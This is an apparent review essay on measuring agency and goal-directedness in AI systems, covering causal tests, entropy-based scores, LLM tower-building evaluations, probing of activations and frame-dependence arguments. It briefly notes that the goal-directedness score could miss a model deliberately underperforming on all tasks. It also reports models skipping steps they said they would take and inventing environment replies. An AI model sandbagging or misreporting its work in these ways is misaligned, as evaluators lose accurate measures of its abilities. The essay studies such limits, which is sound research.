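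Their main example is another mouse, this time in the middle of three squares with ice on the floor. It chooses left or right, and ends up in the square it chose with probability 0.75, but otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is in the right square with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese by reaching the right square when the cheese is there (0.75 × 0.9) or by slipping left when the cheese is on the left (0.25 × 0.1). The total is 0.70, against 0.30 for choosing left. The experimenter can then change the ice or the usual place of the cheese:

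| Chance of ending up where it chose | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | Right |

The mouse has to be able to find out about each change, for example through many trials under the new conditions. If its choice then changes as the table predicts, it passes the test. A mouse that always goes right fails, even though going right was optimal at the start.

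Kenton and colleagues turn this into a procedure for finding agents in a system where they have not been identified in advance. The procedure distinguishes ordinary variables, such as the mouse's choice on one trial, from the mechanisms behind them, such as the mouse's rule for choosing, how slippery the ice is and where the cheese usually is. The experimenter changes one mechanism and checks whether a second one responds, with everything else held fixed. In the example, the mouse's rule responds to changes in the ice and the cheese, but neither of those responds to changes in any other mechanism.

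The next step distinguishes what the mouse wants from what it uses to get it. When the experimenter makes the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to changes in the ice, so it cared about its position only as a means. But it still adapts to the cheese when getting it affects nothing else, and stops adapting only if its choice no longer has any effects. The procedure therefore labels the choice as a decision and the cheese as the goal.

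Kenton and colleagues prove that this works if the experimenter can change every relevant mechanism, each agent responds to every change with an optimal policy, and agents never switch between equally good policies without a reason. Real mice meet the last two conditions imperfectly, so a mouse that fails to adapt may not be an agent, or may just be slow to learn. The procedure can also miscount agents. If a person and a robot share exactly the same goal, it treats all their decisions as belonging to one agent.

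The procedure can expose mistakes in arguments about safety. One worry is that recommender systems may push users towards extreme views, which make their clicks easier to predict. Tom Everitt and colleagues had proposed rewarding such a system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, rather than for real clicks, and argued that it would then have no incentive to change the user's opinions. But a company would commonly build that model from past clicks. If recommendations influenced people differently, the past clicks would differ, and so would the model and the policy the system learned from it. By the causal test, the system may therefore be influencing its users in a goal-directed way.

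### Thermostats, training and language models

Kenton and colleagues conclude that a thermostat alone is not an agent because it doesn't adapt when its actions have a different effect. If someone replaced the heater with a machine that cools the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, making the room colder. But the thermostat's designers would have designed it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues consider the thermostat together with the process that created it to be an agent. Russell and Norvig similarly attribute a clock's apparent intelligence to its designer.

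They draw a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning. They count the training process as an agent because training in a different environment would generally have produced a different policy. The finished policy generally doesn't count, because it is frozen and can't adapt if its actions start to have different effects.

A language model in use also has frozen weights, but it can act differently when it learns that the effects of an action have changed. For example, if the usual command for running a project's tests starts to publish the software as well, a coding agent can read a warning about this in the project's notes and test the code another way.

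Kenton and colleagues don't discuss this kind of adaptation, and whether the coding agent meets their definition depends on what counts as its policy. In the textbook sense, a policy covers every possible percept sequence, including those that contain the warning. That policy didn't change, so the coding agent fails the test, just as the frozen policy does. If its policy is instead how it behaves in this project after reading the notes, the policy did change and the coding agent passes.

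I think the second reading fits the definition better, since Kenton and colleagues count people as agents because they usually adapt when suitably informed. One could also describe a person as following a single fixed rule that covers every piece of news they might hear. However, this reading also counts some very simple systems as agents. A thermostat with one extra line of code could reverse its switch whenever heating seemed to make the room colder, which would let it adapt to the swapped machine but to nothing else.

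MacDermott and colleagues make a related objection to the causal procedure. The same situation can often be drawn with or without separate mechanism variables, and the procedure finds an agent only in the drawing that includes them. Their first mouse has the same causal structure as the mouse on the ice, but they drew it without mechanisms, so the procedure wouldn't identify it as an agent. In the coding example, a modeller could treat the warning as something that changes the agent's rule or as one more input to a fixed rule.

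The extra line in the thermostat is a reason to ask how much a system can adapt to, instead of whether it adapts at all. *Agency from a causal perspective* proposes ways to measure this. One can compare a system's performance with and without a change, for instance by calculating its regret, or how far it falls short of the best possible result. The range of environmental changes it handles well indicates its robustness, and the range of new goals it can take on indicates its generality. On these measures, a coding agent that copes with renamed commands, missing files and new requests would score far higher than the improved thermostat.

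### The rock in the pipe

Kenton and colleagues use the rock to object to Orseau and colleagues' method, which is based only on what a system actually does. If a system's behaviour happens to be ideal for some purpose, the method may wrongly classify it as an agent. They also object that the method is of little use for very simple choices, since no description in terms of goals will be much shorter than "goes left".

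A huge table of random moves that, by sheer coincidence, played excellent Go would probably be a better example than the rock. The rock can be described as a device in a few words, "it stays where it is", so "it wants to block the pipe" is unlikely to be a shorter description. The table would be extremely long to describe as a device, while "it wants to win" would predict its moves well. Orseau and colleagues' method would therefore call the table an agent, but the causal test would not, because the table would make the same moves if the rules of Go changed. Someone who only wanted to predict its next move might reasonably prefer to call it an agent.

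The rock's MEG score depends on how the observer describes it. If the observer describes the rock as having no options, its score is zero. If the observer treats its size as a choice among ten sizes, only one of which blocks the pipe, the rock has the optimal size and gets the maximum score of ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. If the observer then considers ten equally common pipe widths instead of one, each needing a different size of rock, the rock blocks only one pipe in ten. That is no better than choosing a size at random, so its score drops to zero. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that measuring systems under deliberate changes like these might separate real goals from spurious ones, but they leave this to future work.

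| | Orseau and colleagues | MacDermott and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kind of answer | A probability of being an agent | A degree, in nats | Yes or no |
| Rock that fits one pipe | Probably a device | 0 or 2.3 nats, depending on the description | Not an agent |
| Ordinary thermostat | Close to even | 0.69 nats for each decision | Not an agent without its designer |

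The thermostat scores 0.69 nats if each reading calls for one of two actions, on or off, and it always picks the right one. If someone replaces the heater with the cooling machine, the thermostat always picks the wrong action but still scores 0.69, for the same reason that the cheese-avoiding mouse scores so well. With the optional minus sign, the score becomes −0.69. The thermostat behaves the same way with either machine, which is why Kenton and colleagues don't consider it an agent.

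## Testing language models for goal-directedness

A coding agent that leaves two of ten tests failing may lack the ability to fix them, or it may have stopped looking for a fix too soon. We can't tell which from its success rate, or from a measure based on success, such as METR's time horizons. To separate a model's ability from its pursuit of the goal, *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) compares how well models did on a task with how well they should have done, judging by their performance on its parts.

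They define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". A weak model can therefore be fully goal-directed if it makes full use of what ability it has. They object that earlier measures, including maximum entropy goal-directedness, largely track task performance and ignore differences in ability. Their own score is:

GD = (E[R] − E[R₀]) / (E[R*] − E[R₀])

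Here R is the reward the model earns on the task, R₀ is what random actions would earn, and R* is what the model would earn if it fully used its abilities. A score of 1 means full goal-directedness, 0 means the model does no better than chance, and a negative score means it does worse. A score above 1 suggests the researchers underestimated the model's abilities.

### Building towers

The tests take place in a simulated world of three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. The model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. There are four main tasks:

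| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower from two of them | Estimating a height |
| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, as equal as possible | Listing arrangements, evaluating them and picking the best |
| Plan and Execute | Choose the two towers and also build them | The same three, plus building a given arrangement |
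| Combined | Measure the blocks, then choose and build the two towers | All five |

In Plan and Execute, each action has a 20% chance of turning into a random one, and each update has a 20% chance of including an irrelevant excerpt from Wikipedia.

To find E[R*], Everitt and colleagues first gave each model the separate abilities as tasks of their own and recorded its mistakes. They then simulated an agent that made the same mistakes but otherwise acted as well as possible. For Information Gathering, the simulation works like this:

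1. Take the true block heights from one of the model's runs.
2. For each block, pick one of the errors the model made when estimating a height was its only task, and add it to the true height.
3. Choose the two blocks that now seem tallest, and record the true height of the tower they make.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the average.

The paper shows its scores only in charts, so the numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose three blocks are 10, 8 and 6 cm tall. The possible towers are 18, 16 and 14 cm, so a random choice averages 16 cm. If the simulated agent averages 17.6 cm and the real model averages 16.8 cm, the score is:

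GD = (16.8 − 16) / (17.6 − 16) = 0.5

The model gets half the improvement over chance that its measuring ability should allow. A second model might also average 16.8 cm but be worse at measuring, so that its simulated agent averages 16.8 cm too. The second model would score 1, although both models build equally good towers.

### What the models scored

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025: Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash from Google DeepMind; GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o from OpenAI; and Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, which is a score of 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, and scored so close to 1 on Information Gathering and the Combined task that the researchers couldn't be certain they fell short. *GDM paper*, an online commentary on the study, puts both models at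 over 95% and GPT-4 at over 70%.

The models fell short most often in measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and went ahead without doing so. At least three of its readings were wrong, because they were above 10 cm, the maximum block height.

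Taking fewer measurements can also be sensible. In another run, the same model measured four blocks once, saw that two seemed tallest, and measured only those two again. It built the best possible tower with ten measurements. Measuring less doesn't in itself lower the score, which depends on the tower and not on the number of measurements. However, most models that measured less did build worse towers.

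A model might also do worse on a larger task because it has more text to keep track of. To check this, the researchers led the Gemini models through the parts one at a time in a single long conversation. With the partial exception of Gemini 1.5 Flash, the models generally did better this way than when they had to organise the whole task themselves, so the length of the text didn't fully explain their worse performance on larger tasks.

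Everitt and colleagues also used prompts to motivate or demotivate Gemini 2.0 Flash on Information Gathering. Telling it to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, especially with five blocks. The encouragement added no information about the blocks, so ability can't have been the only limit. The discouraging prompt is harder to interpret, since a model that makes less effort in response may just be doing what the user seems to want.

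The paper reports that even when encouraged, the model performed far below its potential. This is hard to reconcile with its near-perfect overall score, unless the gap came mainly from the tasks with five blocks.

### Whether the score separates ability from pursuit

The method assumes that a model makes nearly a full effort on the separate parts, but the measuring task makes this doubtful. Averaging n readings divides the typical error by √n, so the error for a 9 cm block falls from 0.9 cm with one reading to 0.3 cm with nine and 0.09 cm with a hundred. Since the number of readings is unlimited, any model that can take an average could be almost perfectly accurate, but in one sample run Gemini 1.5 Flash stopped after three readings.

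The recorded "ability" therefore already reflects a choice about how much effort to make. A model that took one reading per block in both settings would score about 1, even though it ignored an easy way to do better. Everitt and colleagues assume that small tasks need less goal-directedness than large ones, and the measurement counts support this. But the score can only detect a model that tries less on the whole task than on its parts, so it could miss one that deliberately underperformed on both.

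Combining skills may also be a separate ability. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agent failures, reports that agents often fail a whole task after getting most of the individual tool calls right. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that the models they tested nearly always had the right general approach. But on three of the four tasks, the researchers had to hint that a model's first idea for the towers might not be the best one.

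Chance is another possible cause of failure. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) examined 515 model-task pairs in which the model succeeded on some runs and failed on others. It attributes the failures to random choices that lead a model away from the solution, on the grounds that a model able to do a task should succeed every time. I doubt that ability is so all-or-nothing. A basketball player who makes 70% of free throws doesn't lose that ability with each miss, but also isn't able to make them all.

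The calculation is also difficult to apply to ordinary work. Suppose a coding agent can find 90% of a set of bugs, and can fix 80% of them when shown where they are. If the two abilities are independent, it should fix 72% unaided. But it could fix 80% if the bugs it can't find are among those it can't fix, or only 70% if the two groups don't overlap. Assuming random edits fix none, an agent that actually fixed 54% would score between 0.68 and 0.77, depending on which prediction is used. *GDM paper* says more generally that the method works only when a task divides cleanly into parts that predict the result.

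A low score shows only that a model isn't fully pursuing the goal in its prompt. Developers may have trained it to keep its answers short, which would conflict with taking dozens of measurements. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found, without using subtasks, that models often left out parts of a request by default but produced longer, more detailed answers when a prompt asked for them.

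### Stability and prediction

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. This is some evidence that the score measures a lasting property of a model, but a fair amount of agreement is to be expected because the tasks share a setting and require several of the same abilities. The scores varied more across tasks than the order did. Several models were fully goal-directed on Cognitive Effort but not on other tasks.

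Everitt and colleagues also compared the score with two other signs of persistence. The first was how a model responded when a tower collapsed partway through and it could rebuild or give up. The results matched the order of the scores except among the Gemini models. The second was the median number of readings a model took when estimating a height, which matched except for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The average number matched much less well, partly because weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same action, so a large number of readings can reflect a malfunction as well as persistence.

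Both comparisons use the same simulated blocks, so they don't show that the score predicts behavior outside that simulation, such as whether a coding agent will keep working on a difficult bug. Everitt and colleagues say that showing this would ideally take hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains.

Newer models have superseded all eight that Everitt and colleagues tested, and nobody seems to have published a repeat on current ones. A repeat would need harder tasks, because a test on which the best models already score over 95% can't show whether their successors are more goal-directed. It would also need a different setup for models that reason at length before acting. The researchers tried some of these models, but they often made up the environment's replies instead of waiting for them.

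Studies of newer models have measured related things:

- *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) scored seven models on separate stages of AI research. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had similar overall results, 0.663 and 0.652, and identical scores for framing a solution, but differed sharply in later stages.
- Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, let models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 choose their own goals. People explored gradually, while most models settled on one solution or did surprisingly badly.
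- Arike, Donoway and colleagues, in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, studied whether an agent departs from its assigned goal over time.

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) looked for explicit goals in the plans models wrote while playing the board game Risk. Gemini mentioned the final objective in 58.5% of its plans, while Claude, Kimi and GPT-5.1 did so in 3.1% or fewer. Models gained an average of 5.2 territories on turns when they mentioned the objective and 4.1 on turns when they didn't. But most of the turns with a mention were presumably Gemini's, so the difference may only show that Gemini was better at Risk. None of these studies compares a model's performance with what its own abilities should allow.

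### Reading a model's activations

Researchers can also look for goal-directedness in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They often use a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict some fact from the activations. In an early attempt, Xu and Rivera extended their work on small simulated environments to Meta's LLaMA-2-7B. They trained some copies of the model on mathematics problems with feedback on every token, and others with feedback on only one random token per problem. They expected the sparser feedback to correspond to more goal-directed behaviour, as sparse rewards do in their theory.

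A classifier trained on one set of problems could still separate the copies on another, and it placed copies with feedback on ten tokens between the two extremes. The style of training therefore leaves a recognisable trace, but that trace may not be goal-directedness, since the experiment didn't test whether the copies with sparser feedback pursued anything more persistently. Xu and Rivera call the results preliminary.

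In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined probes with a test of behaviour. They gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a square grid, with symbols for walls, open squares, the agent and the goal. The model chose one move at a time, and the researchers checked whether each move lay on a shortest route. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open floors to mazes.

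The model made fewer optimal moves on larger and more crowded grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to quirks of the layout. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

The model also picked up a useless key in 17% of runs on grids with no door. When a useless key lay on one of two equally short routes, the model collected it 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The useless key seemed to lower the success rate from 75.5% to 71.4%, but with about 100 runs of each kind, that difference could easily be due to chance.

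The researchers left out partly hidden grids because the models they tried, including the more powerful GPT-5.1-Thinking, kept retracing their steps and heading into known dead ends. They couldn't tell whether the models did this because they lacked ability or because they lacked goal-directedness.

### What the probes recovered

Probes used the model's activations to predict whether each square contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. The best probe was right for about 70% of squares, and up to 75.7% on 11-by-11 grids. It found 83–99% of goals, but often marked neighbouring squares as goals too. When it was limited to a single square, its prediction was on average less than two steps from the right one, even on the largest grids.

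Arghal and colleagues used these decoded maps to reconsider the model's mistakes, since a wrong move might make sense if the model was mistaken about where things were. The table shows the share of moves that were optimal on the real grid, the share that were optimal on the decoded map, and the share of wrong moves that would have been optimal if the decoded map were accurate.

| Grids | Optimal on the real grid | Optimal on the decoded map | Wrong moves that fit the map |
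| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 by 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 11 by 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 15 by 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |
| Open floors, all sizes | 100% | 94.6% | No wrong moves |
| Mazes, all sizes | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

On average across the five grid sizes, 57.9% of wrong moves fit the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that inaccurate beliefs, rather than a lack of goal-directedness, explain a substantial share of the mistakes. This is a promising way to separate the two explanations, but some of the agreement must be due to chance. On a fairly open grid, two of the four directions often lead towards the goal, so a random move would often fit an inaccurate map. The real grid also predicted the model's moves slightly better than the decoded map did (87% against 82.5%), so the model must have been using information that the probe did not recover.

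A second kind of probe tried to predict the model's next ten moves together. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time using activations from before the model reasoned about the grid, and 66.5% using activations from afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing. Using the activations from before reasoning, it got the first five moves all correct 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. However, routes often continue in one direction, so a probe that had learned only that the goal was to the right could do fairly well by predicting "right" five times. The evidence that the model plans several moves is therefore weaker than the evidence that it encodes its next one.

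### Whether a decodable goal is a goal

The prompt marks the goal square with a G, so a model that was only describing the grid would presumably encode the goal's position too. The same probe recovers walls, which the model isn't trying to reach. Decoding a location shows that the model has the information, but a further experiment is needed to show that the information guides what the model does.

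Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activations with those from a grid where the goal or the agent was somewhere else, and checked whether the model's move changed. Replacing activations in one layer at a time changed the move in none of 456 attempts. Replacing them in every layer always changed it, but doing that for the part of the text containing the grid is much like showing the model a different grid. They leave open what causal role the decoded information plays.

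Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, found better causal evidence in a coding model, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Their prompts listed several operations for the model to program in order, such as checking a list for palindromes. The researchers identified 122 attention heads (components that bring in information from earlier text) whose output indicated the next operation. Three tokens before the code for that operation began, a description generated from the output was right about 90% of the time. Transferring the output from a Python program to a C++ program usually made the model write the Python program's operation in C++.

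In another experiment, the researchers made a larger set of 250 heads read the task list from a different prompt. The model then wrote the operation from that prompt about 94% of the time. This is much stronger evidence than a successful probe, because changing what the heads read changed what the model did, and the model produced its own implementation of the operation in another programming language.

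Sen Sharma and colleagues think the model doesn't carry its goal over from one token to the next. It seems to keep rereading the task in the prompt, comparing it with the code written so far and working out what remains. Some philosophers and psychologists think an intention must be a single state that lasts until the agent carries it out, and by that standard the model has no goal. Others require only that the goal's content be explicitly represented whenever it causes behaviour, and the model seems to meet that standard.

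I think the second standard is more useful, even setting aside the objection that goals depend partly on how an observer describes a system. A person who checks a shopping list in every aisle still has the goal of buying what is on it. But the model's dependence on the list would matter in practice if larger coding agents work the same way. If the harness dropped an instruction when summarising a long conversation, the agent could no longer reread it and might stop pursuing that part of the task, even though its abilities hadn't changed.

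## Whether agency depends on the observer's choices

Before testing whether a coding agent pursues a goal, an evaluator has to decide what the coding agent consists of. It could be the language model alone, the model with its harness and tools, or the whole deployment, including the user who approves its commands. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that nobody can judge a system's agency without making choices of this kind. They define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, and take their conditions for it largely from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's *Defining Agency*. Each condition requires the observer to choose something:

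- The system has a boundary. The observer chooses where the boundary runs.
- The system is the source of its own actions. The observer chooses which causes and effects to include when checking this.
- The system has a goal. The observer chooses what counts as pursuing a goal in a meaningful way.
- The system adapts its behaviour to the goal. The observer chooses which changes count as adaptation.

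A frame is a set of these four choices. Abel and colleagues call the choices arbitrary and conclude that agency is always relative to a frame. This goes further than Russell and Norvig's remark that agency is a tool for analysing systems. Abel and colleagues argue philosophically, without defining frames mathematically or proving their claim, and they leave open how to choose a frame.

Their premises are also more modest than the word "arbitrary" suggests. For example, they claim only that in some cases two plausible choices lead to different answers about the source of actions. A healthy adult might count as an agent in every plausible frame. The argument supports the view that every verdict assumes a frame, but not that changing the frame would always change the verdict.

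### Where the agent ends

Abel and colleagues borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a person holds a stick. Depending on what the person is doing, the stick may be part of what they act and observe with, or just another object. Software raises the same problem. The 2014 paper *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* points out that when a program is one long series of instructions, it isn't always clear which lines are the agent and which are its environment.

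Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent can't change arbitrarily as part of its environment, so the boundary between the two marks the limit of the agent's absolute control rather than its knowledge. Under this rule, a robot's motors and sensors usually belong to its environment, and a person's muscles and bones do too.

For the coding agent, this rule counts roughly the language model alone as the agent. The model can produce any text, including a request to run a command, but it can't guarantee that the command will run, because the user may refuse it in Manual mode and the classifier may block it in Auto mode. The model also doesn't control how the harness summarises a long conversation. Read strictly, the rule even puts the model's weights outside the agent, since the agent can't change them while it is running.

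However, the rule only determines what to leave out. In Auto mode the agent can rewrite most of a project's files at will, yet nobody would call those files part of the agent. The rule also can't be the starting point, because an observer needs a candidate agent before asking what that agent controls. The three candidates give different answers:

| What counts as the agent | Its actions | The user's approval | What it can carry over to the next session |
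| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model | Text, including requests to use tools | Comes from the environment | Nothing, since its weights are fixed |
| The model with its harness and tools | Edits and commands | Comes from the environment | Whatever the harness saves |
| The whole deployment with its user | Changes to the project | Is a step inside the agent | Whatever the harness saves and the user remembers |

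In the last row, switching from Manual mode to Auto mode doesn't make the agent more independent of its operator, because the operator is part of the agent.

Sutton and Barto accept that the boundary between agent and environment can depend on the purpose. One part of a complicated robot may make high-level decisions that another part receives as input, and each part can be an agent with its own boundary. Gupta (2024), in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that the distinction between actions and observations can also shift as an agent's control and understanding grow.

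Observers who draw an agent's boundary in different places are not choosing arbitrarily if they are trying to answer different questions. A developer comparing two models has reason to consider only the model, while a company buying a coding product cares about the model and harness together. An investigator asking why someone's database disappeared may need to include the user who approved the command.

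There can also be technical reasons to accept more than one boundary. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) discusses actor-critic systems, in which an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" learns to predict their rewards. The actor tries to get high predictions and the critic tries to make accurate ones, so one can model them as two agents. One can also model them as a single agent that tries to maximise the real reward, and the paper treats this as a valid simplification of the two-agent model.

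Some researchers want the system to determine its own boundary. Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent to define its own individuality, but Abel and colleagues replace this requirement with the observer's choice. *When is an action caused from within?* (2019) also suggests defining an agent as an open physical system that defines and maintains its own causal borders. A coding agent probably doesn't do this, since engineers decide which computers it runs on and which files it can reach. This approach would leave the observer less choice, but it would exclude most of the software that evaluators want to compare, as would a definition based on autopoiesis.

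### What moving the boundary changes

*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) examines what happens in reinforcement learning when researchers redraw that boundary without changing the program. For example, many programs that play video games shrink the screen image before processing it. Researchers can treat the shrinking as part of the agent or as part of the game.

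In Jiang's simplest example, two situations are equally likely and only one action is available. The action earns 1 in the first situation and 0 in the second. The program can't tell them apart and predicts 0.5 for both. If the step that merges them counts as part of the agent, each prediction is wrong by 0.5. If it counts as part of the environment, there is only one situation, with an average reward of 0.5, and the prediction is exactly right. The program earns an average of 0.5 either way, but a standard formula guarantees at least 0.5 when the step is part of the environment and only −0.5 when it is part of the agent.

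Jiang shows that the expected reward of a fixed policy doesn't depend on the boundary between agent and environment, because anyone can estimate it by running the program many times and averaging the results. The best possible policy can depend on the boundary, and so can any score that compares a system with that policy.

Suppose a coding agent's harness truncates long error reports, and the missing lines would show which of two equally likely faults caused a failure. The agent guesses and fixes half of the bugs. Two evaluators would report the same success rate but could disagree about how far the agent fell short of the best possible agent. An evaluator who treats the truncation as part of the environment would find no shortfall, because no agent could have done better with the same information. An evaluator who treats it as part of the agent would find a shortfall of 50 percentage points,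 because a better agent would have read the whole report and fixed every bug.

An evaluator who redraws the agent's boundary to count the user as part of the environment hasn't changed the system, so the success rate will stay the same. Testing the agent with no user present does change the system and may lower the success rate.

### The source of an action

Abel and colleagues compare a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over with a bird that flaps its wings. The wall's movement comes from the ball and its operator, whereas the bird's movement seems to come from the bird. But if a cat startled the bird, an observer could trace the movement back to the cat. The observer therefore has to choose which causes to consider in order to decide where an action starts.

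Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their causal test for agents is relative to "a choice of variables that appear in our causal model". But the experimenter doesn't choose the result of each experiment, because they require a procedure for measuring and setting every variable. In their example of a mouse on ice, an experimenter who leaves the ice out of the model will never discover that the mouse adapts to it. An experimenter who includes the ice has to change how slippery it is and see what happens, and so learns more about the mouse.

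Timing causes more serious disagreement. Kenton and colleagues distinguish changes made before an agent settles on its policy from changes made afterwards, when it has no chance to adapt. A mouse that can learn only between trials will adapt to a lasting change in the ice but not to a change during one trial. Similarly, a coding agent whose developer retrains it every few months may fail to adapt to a new programming language this week but adapt by next spring, if retraining counts as adaptation. As with the thermostat and its designer, the observer has to say whether the system includes the process that produced it.

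### Goals and adaptation

An observer can describe any system as if it had a goal. Abel and colleagues imagine a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20°C, which an observer could say "wants" the room to be 20°C. An observer could also say that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone it is a rock. Abel and colleagues also mention a known problem in inferring rewards from behaviour. If the reward is zero whatever happens, every action is optimal, so this "goal" is consistent with any behaviour.

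Most of these examples are easy to dismiss. A goal that is consistent with any behavior doesn't help predict what a system will do, so maximum entropy goal-directedness gives it a score of zero. Turning the dial to 18°C will distinguish the broken thermostat from a working one. But the observer still has to choose which goals to consider and how high a system must score to count as wanting something.

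Whether a system is adaptive depends even more plainly on the observer's choice. Abel and colleagues quote the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something. A fixed policy that responds differently to different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the policy itself has to change. The coding agent's result on the causal test was unclear for the same reason. Observers' disagreement about whether a system is adaptive disappears once each says what the system adapts to and what has to change.

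### Objections to measuring goals from behaviour

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that there is no objective measure of goal-directedness, because a score reflects only how well a system fits the observer's model of it. They object separately to tests of behaviour and to tests of a system's internal workings.

Their first objection to behavioural tests concerns goals that a system can't affect. Maximum entropy goal-directedness is zero for any such goal, so if there is no cheese in the grid, a mouse looking for cheese scores the same as one wandering at random. It would be wrong to infer from the zero that the first mouse doesn't want cheese, but the evaluator can fix this problem by adding cheese to the grid.

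In another example, a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. As with the rock in the pipe, the score depends on the description, because the mouse can still affect which side it enters the black hole from.

Rajcic and Søgaard raise a better objection, about how precisely to describe a goal. A mouse may want this piece of cheese or any cheese, now or later, and a tennis player may want to win or to win quickly. A coding agent may be trying to make the tests pass, or to make them pass without slowing the program. An evaluator can tell these two goals apart with a task where the easiest fix makes the program slow. But each further yes-or-no detail doubles the number of possible goals, so ten details give 1,024. No evaluator can rule out every alternative, so a result can only distinguish between the goals tested.

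Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that respond to each other. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, which depends on what it expects the first to do, and the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of decisions. The same problem could arise with a coding agent and its user. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone can calculate an exact score in such cases, but a quantity can be objective and still be too hard to calculate. They also say that failing to measure something isn't evidence that it is absent.

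### Objections to looking for goals inside a system

The internal tests face a different difficulty, which philosophers call multiple realizability. Two systems can pursue the same goal through different internal processes, so a probe trained on one may fail on the other. A goal may also depend on the outside world. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that finds cheese by looking for something yellow. A perfect record of its internal states might show only the colour, even though its goal is cheese.

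They support the first point with an experiment. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks that involved sorting points into groups. They then trained probes to identify a network's task from its weights. With enough networks for a reliable result, neither simple nor more complex probes did better than chance.

These probes failed, but the information may still have been there. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the type of probe may be responsible. Their probes also read raw weights, whereas those in the previous section read a single model's activations as it ran. Sorting points is also a doubtful example of pursuing a goal. Multiple realizability is a strong objection to a universal goal detector, but a much weaker one to an experiment on a single model. In one such experiment, Sen Sharma and colleagues changed what certain attention heads read, which changed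 what the model programmed.

Rajcic and Søgaard warn that anyone who probes for intentional behaviour "will of course find instances of it". That isn't always true, since the mouse that always goes left scored zero for wanting cheese. They accept that the existing measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings, and they propose studying agents in realistic simulations with other agents. The designer of a simulation also has to choose which people and situations to simulate, and Rajcic and Søgaard admit that the ways people use language models will keep changing.

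### A proposed test that doesn't depend on the observer

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that frame dependence would make agency a property of perspective rather than of the system. They look instead for something that every agent must have, whoever is observing it, and sort systems into three classes by how they turn an input I into an output R:

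- Class I: R(t) = α(t) I(t) + ε(t). The system scales its input by α, which doesn't depend on the input, and has no memory.
- Class II: R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t). The system transforms its input by a fixed rule, T, which can make use of a memory of earlier inputs.
- Class III: Rₜ = Tₜ[Iₜ] + εₜ, where Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ). The rule itself changes after each output, in a way described by G.

In each case ε is random error. Only Class III systems can be agents, though being in Class III isn't enough to make something an agent.

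Kagan and colleagues simulated one system of each class and plotted its output against a regularly repeating input. Their Class I system, a thermostat, produced two fixed lines. Their Class II system was a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltage previously applied to it. It repeatedly traced the same loop, a sign of memory. For Class III, they added a slow mechanism that adjusted the memristor's sensitivity, and the loop gradually drifted.

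The simulated thermostat is unusual because its switch follows a timer regardless of the input. A real thermostat doesn't fit the paper's description of Class I either. According to the paper, you can work out a Class I system's input from its output, apart from the noise, but when a heater is on, the temperature could be 15°C or 17°C. Since the paper allows T to include thresholds, an ordinary thermostat seems to belong in Class II. It still isn't in Class III, so the paper's conclusion that it is not an agent still holds.

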